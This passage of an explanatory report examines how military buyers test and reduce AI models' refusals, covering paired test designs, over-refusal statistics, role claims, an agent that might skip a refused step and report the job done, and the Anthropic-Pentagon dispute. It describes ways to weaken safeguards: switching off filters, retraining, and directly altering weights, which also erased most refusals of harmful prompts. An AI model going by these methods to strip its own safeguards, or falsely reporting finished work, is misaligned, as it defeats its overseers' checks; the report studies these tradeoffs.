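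### Facts that the model cannot see

If a tester paired the patrol leader's question about roadside signs with the same question from someone planning an ambush, every model would answer both at the same rate, apart from chance, and J would be 0. Better judgement could not change this as long as the model gets only the words of the question, so the armed force has to control who can use the model or give it reliable information about the user.

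Whether an attack is lawful may also depend on facts about the target that a planner's request may not mention, such as who is crossing a bridge when it is attacked. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough, because real conflicts also contain complicated cases without a clear line.

A tester could write three versions of such a request: one with facts that make the attack lawful, one with facts that make it unlawful, and one with neither. When the facts are missing, the best reply is probably to ask for them or to explain what the answer depends on. Scoring every reply as either an answer or a refusal would misjudge these replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth, who point out that standard evaluations often count a clarifying question as a refusal, give it a category of its own.

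A tester also needs a category for partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers with caveats to 64.3% of the dual-use requests in RefusalBench. Someone has to read such answers, because a cautious one may be just what a planner needs or may contain the one dangerous detail.

The model can often propose something lawful. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with country and place names removed, and asked for a course of action. Three military-law experts turned the legal principles into checklists. The one for proportionality compares the expected military advantage with the anticipated harm to civilians. Three models then judged the answers against the checklists, but all three were also among the nine being tested.

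Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios and complied with the law in 92.0% of the decisions that the experts' lists covered. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more (18.4%) and complied slightly less often (88.5%). Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, refused 1.5% and complied in only 31.0%. Its answer rate would look excellent on a test like EdgeRunner's, although most of its decisions broke the law.

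In Li and colleagues' figures, the correlation between refusal rates and legal compliance across the nine models is about 0.69, which doesn't support their conclusion that the two are "completely decoupled". The small models refused least and broke the law most, probably because they were less capable in general. The results do support the narrower claim that a buyer can't use the refusal rate to pick the most law-abiding of the large models.

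Refusals also varied by region. The closed commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the post-Soviet region, which Li and colleagues describe as equally violent. Since the names had been removed, the models must have recognised the conflicts from other details. Pairs of scenarios that set the same events in different regions would show whether the region itself causes the refusals.

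### Testing the people who use the model

Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a professor of international law, think that testing the model alone misses much of the danger. In their view, testers should evaluate the whole system: the model, its data and screens, its operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model may do well in a fixed test and still contribute to unlawful attacks if its users have only seconds to check each suggestion. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

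Shoker and Dorsey also want to reverse the burden of proof. Before using such a system, states should have to show that it can operate within the law, and companies should give them enough information to do so. AI companies currently set most of their own safety standards, Shoker and Dorsey write, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover international law or military decision support.

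Shoker and Dorsey are right that no score on paired requests can establish that an attack would be lawful. Precaution, for example, depends on what the people involved could feasibly have checked, and testing the model's replies can't measure that. They add that better technology can raise this standard by making more precautions feasible. But their article contains no test design or pass mark, and a buyer still needs to know whether the model can tell lawful requests from unlawful ones before letting people use it.

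The paired design could extend to those people. Testers could give trained staff the model's replies to both halves of each pair and ask them to approve or reject each reply, first with plenty of time and then at the pace of a real operation. If the staff caught 18 of 20 unlawful suggestions with ten minutes for each but only 8 with 20 seconds, the faster pace would account for ten of the 12 misses, and giving staff more time might help much more than retraining the model to refuse more.

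## What happens to a model when its refusals are reduced?

An agency that finds too many false refusals has at least six authorised ways to reduce them. The cheapest ones change only the system around the model, so they leave its trained refusals in place. The others change the model itself and can affect much more than its refusals.

| Route | What changes | Who has to agree | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
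| Telling the model its setting | The instructions it receives | The user, or whoever runs the service | Unreliable, and may increase refusals |
| Switching off runtime filters | Software around the model | The provider, unless the customer runs the model itself | Loses a second check on requests and replies |
| A provider's government version | Trained behaviour | The provider and the agency | Dependence on the provider |
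| Further training | Knowledge and trained behaviour | Whoever holds the weights, within the licence | Data and staff, perhaps with no effect on refusals |
| Direct alteration | The weights | Whoever holds the weights, within the licence | Accuracy, and perhaps refusals worth keeping |
| Training a military model from the start | Most or all of the trained behaviour | The developer and the buyer | The most expensive route, and untested |

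### Telling the model who is asking

An agency can easily add a sentence of explanation to a prompt and remove it the next day. In the student cyber-defence contest, however, the models refused more often when students said they had permission. The students chose when to say this, so it is unclear whether the claim itself caused the refusals.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* by sending the same requests with and without a stated role. They gave four small downloadable models 1,000 harmless requests about subjects such as violence and crime. The user claimed to be a defence lawyer in some runs and legal counsel at a national supreme court in others.

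Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and the Swiss model Apertus 8B all refused significantly more when the user claimed either role. Gemma and Apertus refused more after these polite claims than after an instruction to ignore their restrictions, a known type of attack. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests when the user stated no role and about as few when the user claimed one.

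The researchers also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama refused 18.8% of the English versions without the supreme-court claim and 69.0% with it, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost none either way. The claim's effect also varied by language. On the harmless requests, it multiplied Apertus's refusals by about 16 in French but only by about two in German. A multinational headquarters would therefore need to test a model in every language its staff use.

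Kucherenko and colleagues expect military users to have the same problem, but they tested only legal roles, stated in the user's request, and only models of about eight billion parameters or fewer. Standing instructions from the operator could work differently, although Gupta and Tanwisuth found that such instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses and have little effect on how well it distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones.

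An attacker can also claim a role, so a stated role would be better evidence if it reached the model through a channel that users can't write to and that the provider had trained the model to trust.

Campbell and colleagues worry most about automated agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person checking each one. Operators often describe an agent's authority in its instructions, which might make refusals more likely. A person can reword a refused request, but an agent might skip the refused step and report the job as done, leaving a computer system exposed. This is a prediction, because the contest data came from people typing single requests.

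### Switching off the filters

Turning off a runtime filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it shouldn't make the model less accurate. It also doesn't reduce refusals that come from training, which seem to be the large majority. Only eight of the 31 public models that FitzGerald and colleagues tested returned any blank replies to the veterans' questions, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so more than 5% of the time.

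Removing filters would raise Sonnet's answer rate from 46.6% to 59.4% if filters caused all of its blank responses and the model would have answered every blocked question. GPT-5.2 returned no blanks and refused 95.2% of questions, so removing a filter would probably have made no difference unless the filter sent worded refusals, which the test would attribute to the model.

Filters can also help a provider see how a customer uses its model. OpenAI says its control of the servers and filters lets it verify independently that the Department of War stays within the limits in their contract. Switching the filters off would therefore remove some of the provider's oversight as well as allow replies that the filters would have blocked.

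### Versions that providers make for governments

Anthropic's Claude Gov is the clearest example of a commercial model that its provider has changed to refuse less. Anthropic's 2025 announcement mentioned fewer refusals only in connection with classified information. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the Department of War, more broadly describes Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse" requests that would be prohibited for civilians, and its examples include military operations and threat analysis.

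The models may have changed between the two documents. But Anthropic also had a reason to describe the same models more broadly, because it was trying to show a court how far it had accommodated the military. Neither document gives a refusal rate, so an outsider can't tell whether Claude Gov would answer half of the veterans' questions or nearly all of them.

Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. It could have done so and still refuse less, but at least some of the criteria for passing presumably had to differ, since a reply that counts as a failure for the public model may be what an intelligence agency wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the general-access models and acknowledges that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. If Claude Gov is one of those, a tester can't simply use the constitution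 to decide which of its refusals are correct.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* interprets the complaint to mean that the usual bans on weapons work and on destroying critical infrastructure don't apply when Claude serves the military. This seems to go further than the complaint's examples, and Anthropic's published exceptions for governments keep the ban on designing or using weapons. Refusal rates for each subject would show what the model does in practice.

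A model that refuses less may attempt tasks nobody has prepared it for. According to the complaint, Anthropic has not trained or tested Claude or Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. The company gives this as a reason for keeping its restriction on that use.

A provider may be unable to correct a model once it is deployed on a classified network. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it can't manipulate Claude after such a deployment. According to a court declaration reported by AIChief, a website about AI, the Pentagon would have to approve any change and help install it, and Anthropic can't see what users type. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the government was arguing that the company could disrupt military operations. If the declaration is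 right, an agency that finds a false refusal has to report it and wait for a new version, and Anthropic won't learn of a harmful answer unless someone tells it.

An agency that relies on a provider's version can also lose it for reasons unrelated to how well it works. The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products after a months-long dispute over what they could be used for, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

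OpenAI describes a different approach to classified work. It says it involves its own security-cleared staff and is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security tasks. It claims that other AI labs have reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI names no lab and gives no measurements, and it made the claim while arguing that its own contract was better than Anthropic's.

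In August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil to its approved tools for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes it as a day-to-day assistant. *Perilous Surrender*, a Savage Minds commentary hostile to the Pentagon's use of AI, reports that OpenAI vice president Joe Larson, a former senior Pentagon official, said the product pairs powerful tools with "clear safeguards".

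Security testing and a promise of safeguards don't show whether ChatGPT Mil refuses less than the public ChatGPT.

### Further training, or a different starting model

An agency or contractor that holds a model's weights can train it further without involving the provider, if the licence allows it. The result depends heavily on the content of the training examples. EdgeRunner 20B, for example, learned a great deal about military subjects but refused almost as often as before.

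Training can weaken refusals when designed to, and FitzGerald and colleagues cite earlier research in which further training overrode a model's safety behaviour. For military use, the more interesting option would be to train a model on matched examples that answer lawful requests and refuse similar unlawful ones. That might improve the model's judgement as well as make it less reluctant. EdgeRunner's study did not test this, so it can't show how this option compares with the more drastic ones.

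A developer can also start from a model that refuses less. EdgeRunner Medium, the company's Mistral-based model, answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions without direct alteration. The altered version of EdgeRunner 20B answered 69.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. EdgeRunner might have avoided most of the problem by choosing a different starting model, although that choice also affects the finished model's knowledge and hardware requirements.

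### Altering the weights directly

In direct alteration, an engineer changes a downloadable model's weights, without further training, to weaken whatever in them produces refusals. The provider doesn't have to take part and may never know.

FitzGerald and colleagues tested 24 versions of EdgeRunner 20B, some barely altered and others altered heavily. They ran each version on the refusal questions, ten tests of military knowledge and seven general tests. The table shows a selection. Losses are percentages of the unaltered model's score, so a 14.3% loss would lower a score of 70% to 60%.

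| Veterans' questions answered (%) | Average change on military tests (%) | Average change on general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (unaltered) | – | – |
| 29.6 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 50.2 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 69.5 | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| 79.6 | −4.8 | −3.0 |
| 88.2 | −7.1 | −3.8 |
| 93.1 | −14.3 | −5.6 |
| 82.7 | −34.2 | −10.3 |

Raising the share of the veterans' questions that the model answered by 66.5 points, to 69.5%, lowered its military scores very little. Raising it another 23.6 points, to 93.1%, lowered those scores by a further 12.3% of their original value, about 17 times as much for each point gained. No version answered more than 93.1% of the questions. The most heavily altered version answered only 82.7%, perhaps because its replies had become too poor to count as answers, and its military scores fell by about a third.

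The averages don't show how much the losses varied by subject. At 93.1%, the model lost 28% on a human resources test and 24% on one about the C-130 transport aircraft, but only 4% on cyber operations. Its losses on the three combat medicine tests ranged from 8% to 13%. The same reduction in refusals would therefore affect a personnel office more than a medical unit.

The most worrying loss is on TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions about subjects such as health and law. Even the version that answered 69.5% did 13% worse on it, while its average loss on the other six general tests was only about 0.4%. Making a model less likely to refuse requests might also make it less likely to contradict false beliefs, though EdgeRunner did not test this explanation. If a medic believes something untrue about treating wounds, a model that agrees could be worse than one that refuses to answer.

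Users would have trouble noticing the decline. The researchers read cases that the original model got right and a heavily altered version got wrong, and found no obvious pattern. The altered model reasoned at the same length but was wrong more often.

Whether reducing refusals is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often people ask questions that the original model would refuse. Suppose a unit sends 10,000 requests, of which 200 resemble the veterans' questions, and the original model handles 80% of the other 9,800 correctly. If the losses on military tests carry over to ordinary work, the version that answers 69.5% of the veterans' questions would answer 133 more of the sensitive requests than the original and make 157 more mistakes on the rest. Switching from that version to the one that answers 93.1% would add only 47 more answers, but about 960 more mistakes.

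These counts give equal weight to a medic's urgent question and a typing error in a leave form, which nobody should do in practice. They also include every new answer as a gain, even if it is wrong. Still, they show why a small average loss can matter when it applies to all of a unit's work. The unit could limit this loss by keeping the original model and sending only refused requests to the altered one, but the altered model would then receive every request that the original was right to refuse.

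### A check that missed the damage

Engineers often judge how much an alteration has changed a model by comparing the two versions' predictions. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability. If the original gives a word probability p and the altered model gives it q, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

D = Σ p × log(p / q),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the possible words. D is 0 if the two sets of predictions are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

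FitzGerald and colleagues also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. Its divergence was only 0.10, and it answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%. But it lost 12.3% on the general tests, including 27.8% on very difficult science questions and 18.2% on school mathematics. The EdgeRunner version that answered 69.5% had a higher divergence, 0.43, but lost only 2.3% on the same tests, so choosing the model with the lower divergence would have meant choosing the more damaged one.

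The most likely reason is that the check covers only the prompts engineers run it on. The model's predictions can change slightly on those prompts but greatly on others, and one wrong step can ruin a long calculation. A low divergence can't replace tests of the actual work, so a buyer needs to repeat those tests after every alteration.

### What EdgeRunner did not test

The experiment did not test whether the altered model still declined unlawful military requests, because the veterans wrote only questions that they considered legitimate.

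The results hint that the alteration reduced refusals of supposedly harmful requests as well as legitimate ones. The researchers also recorded refusals on a separate set of non-military prompts used in making the alteration, apparently ones that models are supposed to decline. The least altered version refused 95% of these prompts. The version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions refused 57% of the non-military prompts, and the version that answered 93.1% of the questions refused 10%.

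These figures don't measure how well the model distinguishes lawful from unlawful orders, but a paired test before and after the alteration could. Until someone runs one, a buyer should assume that an altered model may have lost refusals that the buyer's own lawyers would want to keep. Losing those refusals would also make a stolen copy more dangerous.

### Training a military model without refusals

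FitzGerald and colleagues regard direct alteration as a stopgap. They conclude that only a model designed for the military "from the ground up" can combine the highest accuracy with no refusals or deflections. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of general text and then shape how it behaves. EdgeRunner wants to redo only the second stage, and perhaps some training between the two, without the examples that teach a model to refuse soldiers.

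A good argument for training a model without refusal examples is that it avoids the damage caused by removing unwanted refusals later. The developer could also write the rules for soldiers from the beginning, instead of adapting rules meant for the public. But the paper contains no model trained in this way, so its figures measure only the damage from altering an existing model, not how well the alternative would work. Even without the refusal examples, a model might pick up some refusals from general text that includes other chatbots' replies. The developer would also have to reteach any useful behaviour that the original second stage of training had provided.

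The company's results make the need for full retraining less clear than its conclusion suggests. The average loss was small when models answered around 70% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues call the losses unacceptable at answer rates in the high 90s, but the questions are deliberately difficult, and few units would need such a rate on them. The case for full retraining would be stronger if the loss on the truthfulness test turns out to affect real answers, or if altering a model removes its refusals of unlawful requests.

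EdgeRunner benefits if buyers decide that adapting a commercial model isn't enough, although the paper also includes results that reflect badly on the company's own model. This commercial interest is more of a reason to doubt the paper's conclusion than to doubt its measurements, because the conclusion goes beyond what the company tested.

The paper's final statement limits what "eliminating refusals" can mean, because FitzGerald and colleagues want to keep many safety behaviours and to keep models with reduced safety behaviour away from vulnerable people, including children. Both aims are consistent with their conclusion if developers can leave out only the training examples that make a model refuse legitimate missions.

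Lawful and unlawful military requests often share a subject. If developers leave out every training example of declining a violent request, the model has little basis for learning that it may help plan an attack on an enemy position but not on a hospital full of patients. "Zero refusals" is a sensible target for the veterans' questions, which are all supposed to be legitimate, but a poor one for everything a soldier might type. EdgeRunner could test the narrower version of its proposal by training two models from the same starting point, one with no examples of refusing military requests and one with examples of refusing only unlawful ones. If both answered the veterans' questions equally often, the second would be the better model to buy.

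## Who may decide that a model should refuse less?

A buyer who wants a model that refuses only unlawful requests first has to settle who may decide what the model refuses. The U.S. government and Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, have disputed this for most of 2026. The Department of War holds that the law limits what it may do with a model, and that applying the law is the government's job. Anthropic holds that a company may also withhold its model from uses that the model can't handle reliably or that the company rejects. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in March 2026, opens with these two positions.

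### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Anthropic was an established supplier to American defence and intelligence agencies when the dispute began. The agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for these customers was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

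In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to Genai.mil, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand general policy. His AI strategy calls for models free from usage-policy limits on lawful military work and requires an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to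 national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Hegseth eventually designated Anthropic under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. The dates in the table come from Lin's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and press reports.

| Date (2026) | Event |
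|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth's strategy requires "any lawful use" clauses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; OpenAI signs a contract for classified networks |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic goes to court in California and Washington |
| 26 March | The California court grants a preliminary injunction against the government |
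| 8 April | The Washington appeals court declines to suspend the § 4713 designation |
| April | Google reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon |
| 27 August | The California court rules the § 3252 designation unlawful |
| September | The department announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the § 4713 designation by two votes to one |
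| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. The company said Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection could therefore cease to apply if the model became more reliable.

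Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But the company also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model would make that problem worse, so no test result could resolve this objection.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department in January that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. Both can be true, but together they gave the department some reason to doubt that a better model would end the restrictions. A named test with a pass mark would have given both sides something to check, at least for autonomous weapons.

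Vals AI later found that the public version of Claude often marked a school as a military target. This finding supports the claim about reliability, but it can't show how Claude Gov would perform in a weapon.

### The case for leaving it to the government

At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. The principle behind this is serious. Voters can remove a government, Congress can cut its funds and courts can rule against it, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. A supplier that may decide which lawful operations its product supports has some influence over military policy without any of that accountability.

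Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to private companies making decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility, including those about guardrails, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). She doesn't conclude that models should refuse less, and a state could accept her argument and still impose stricter limits than any company has proposed.

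Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, makes a more practical argument. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. If contractors can't use a model for their main work, the department can hardly build on it.

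This describes a wider restriction than the one the talks broke down over. Anthropic's published exceptions for governments keep a ban on designing or using weapons, but Lin found it undisputed that the company had agreed to remove most of its restrictions for the department and had refused to remove only two. Michael may have been thinking of the published rules, or of contractors who buy Claude on ordinary terms.

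Michael also says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The idea of a commander waiting on the phone while a supplier decides is probably the best argument for the Pentagon's position. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. An exception by telephone is more permissive than a flat ban, but would be of little use in a fight. The parties could have avoided the problem by agreeing in advance on when exceptions would apply.

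Still, "all lawful uses" is a weak standard for deciding what a model should do. A lawful use can be a bad idea because the model does it badly, and the supplier may know this before the customer does. Manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products can't safely do. The department wants to hear such warnings and make its own decision, which is reasonable if it has the evidence and staff to judge them.

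The standard also doesn't specify who in the government decides. A military lawyer, a procurement officer and a field commander may disagree about whether a request is lawful. The published contract language names no official who has to approve a model that refuses less, so if the medic's unit wants such a model, it can't tell from that language whom to ask.

The department could always have bought another model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to a different supplier, and Lin's order confirms that it is free to choose. The lawsuits are about whether it could go further and treat Anthropic as a threat.

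### What the courts made of a model's refusals

Under § 3252, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Michael set out the government's entire reasoning in a four-page memorandum, which relied partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

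The appeals court in Washington applied the other law, § 4713, and reached the opposite result. The majority said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that a bad motive isn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. They thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary.

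Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters to anyone who tests models because a buyer can plan around a limit the supplier has disclosed, for example by using another model for that task, but may discover a hidden one only when the model refuses in the middle of an operation.

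*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. The best-documented case involved civilian work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic heard of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

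The agency had run into the kind of false refusals that EdgeRunner measured in many companies' models. If such refusals help make a supplier a security risk, the same reasoning could apply to almost any company that trains its models for safety. OpenAI, for example, says it won't give the department models without safety training. The majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so the ruling doesn't mean that refusals alone would make a supplier a security risk. But it gives suppliers another reason to reduce refusals for military customers, and perhaps a reason to say less about the ones that remain.

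The courts also differed on how much control Anthropic has. The government dropped its claim that the company could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it. They send the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its replies with those of earlier models and people. The appeals court nevertheless thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. Lin pointed out that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss a problem.

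One possible explanation is that tests catch common refusals much more easily than rare ones. Suppose a new version refused one in every 1,000 of the department's lawful requests. There would be an 80% chance that it refused none of 221 randomly chosen requests (0.999 to the power of 221). The department would need to test about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Even a much larger test could miss refusals limited to one kind of operation if nobody had written questions about that operation. But this would be true of any supplier's model, so it is a reason to test them all thoroughly, not to single out Anthropic.

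### Where the dispute stands

Because the § 4713 designation remains in force, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the Pentagon. Other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products under the appeals court's ruling. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

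The Pentagon began moving away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, by 11 September, officials expected to have moved all classified AI work by October. Later in September, the department said that it had stopped using the company's products. Michael made a slightly narrower claim in November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said that it did not use Claude for war, for its supply chain or for the things that Anthropic refuses to do.

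A court victory for Anthropic would remove the label but would not restore the contract. Lin's August ruling did not require the department to buy anything, and a new ruling on the other designation presumably wouldn't either.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own contract hours after its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune (2026). The company says it secured the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the published text ties these limits closely to existing rules. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department stopped requiring human control for some weapon, this sentence would no longer bar the models from directing it independently.

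OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The clearest sign of this in the published passages is the date on one Pentagon directive about autonomous weapons, but the sentence on human control has no date. The company may be right about the contract as a whole, but it has released only snippets, as The Intercept noted in March 2026.

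OpenAI obtained firmer wording on surveillance a few days after the announcement. The department may not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the models at all.

OpenAI agreed in writing to broad use of its models but kept considerable practical control through its own security-cleared engineers and its filters, which might stop some requests on a classified network. It can also end the contract if the department breaks the terms. Anthropic insisted on its two limits in writing but had almost no means of enforcing them. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The Pentagon accused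 Anthropic of seeking a veto, but the company could not have stopped any request on a classified network.

Google's April 2026 agreement seems to give the government more control over the guardrails. The Information reported that Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request. "Safety settings" most naturally means runtime filters, so the refusals that Gemini learned in training would probably remain.

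### The contract that mentioned refusal rates

The disputed OpenAI document containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates" goes beyond permission, because it calls for a model that behaves differently. The Intercept obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and published its findings in September 2026. The document, labelled P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. It lists what OpenAI must deliver, including the testing, evaluation and refinement of the "Mission Models".

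The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate signature page shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February, but not which wording they signed. OpenAI says the department proposed the phrase, the company rejected it and the department agreed to remove it.

The government's account took longer to settle. Its lawyer withdrew the initial confirmation of the document within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon official suggested there was "stray voltage" somewhere in the release process and promised a full explanation, but then stopped replying.

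OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the Pentagon's later statements agree with it. But both have an interest in this version, and either could settle the matter by publishing the signed text. The Pentagon's denial also covers only the exact phrase, and a contract could require much the same thing in other words.

If OpenAI's explanation is correct, someone at the Pentagon wanted the company to promise fewer refusals. That makes sense for a buyer, since an "any lawful use" clause can't make a model answer. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards, but it could also mean a low refusal rate on a list of legitimate questions.

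OpenAI's contract of 27 February for classified networks contains the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government has blacked out all the text beneath it. The public therefore can't see what OpenAI has to test, whether it has to reach any refusal rate, or who judges the result.

### Permission to use a model and permission to probe it

An agency permitted to use a model for all lawful purposes may surely ask it the medic's question and record whether it refuses. This is ordinary use, and a test such as EdgeRunner's consists of many such questions. Deliberately trying to get past the guardrails is different, because it looks like an attack to the provider. An agency could argue that security testing is a lawful purpose, but a contractor would be unwise to rely on that argument without the provider's written agreement.

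Vals AI's study shows how uncertain a tester's position can be. The study's requests broke Anthropic's rules, and the company bans users for such violations, but its spokesperson thanked Vals AI for the report and the collaboration, according to IBTimes UK. A contractor may instead lose access to its account halfway through a test. Providers also revise their rules, as Anthropic did in October, so the agreement should name the rules that apply and the kinds of probing they allow.

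The published part of OpenAI's contract requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the department uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. The published terms don't cover whether the department's testers may attack OpenAI's filters, though the blacked-out section may. The testers could measure how the whole system behaves without attacking the filters, but they would learn little about how it holds up against an enemy who has gained access.

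On a classified network, the provider may not be able to tell that anyone is probing its model. Anthropic doesn't supervise the department's evaluations of Claude Gov or see the prompts. The provider's only protection is then its contract. The testers also need approval from whoever is responsible for the network. A contractor that downloads a model and tests it on its own machines doesn't use the provider's servers, but it must still follow the licence and get its military customer's approval for the work.

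No armed force outside the United States appears to have published contract terms of this kind, or rules on who may approve a model that refuses less. An ally that rents an American model would depend on the provider to grant it exceptions, and might not get the terms the Pentagon negotiated. It could avoid this by downloading a model and altering it, as far as the licence allows. Its own officials would then have to decide which refusals to keep, with no provider to check that decision.

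## What can go wrong in the testing itself, and how is it contained?

Even with everyone's permission, a contractor can do harm by testing a model's refusals, because the test produces material that an enemy or a criminal could use. The contractor ends up with a list of things that soldiers want to know, a file of replies that may include dangerous ones, and perhaps notes on how a tester got past the guardrails. If it has also altered a model, it has a copy that refuses very little.

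The basic control is a written scope that the contractor, the military customer and the provider agree on before testing begins. It should list the model versions, accounts and network the testers will use, the subjects they will leave out, the people who may read the replies, and whom to call if something goes wrong. A provider that knows about a test can also distinguish it from a real attack and help stop the test.

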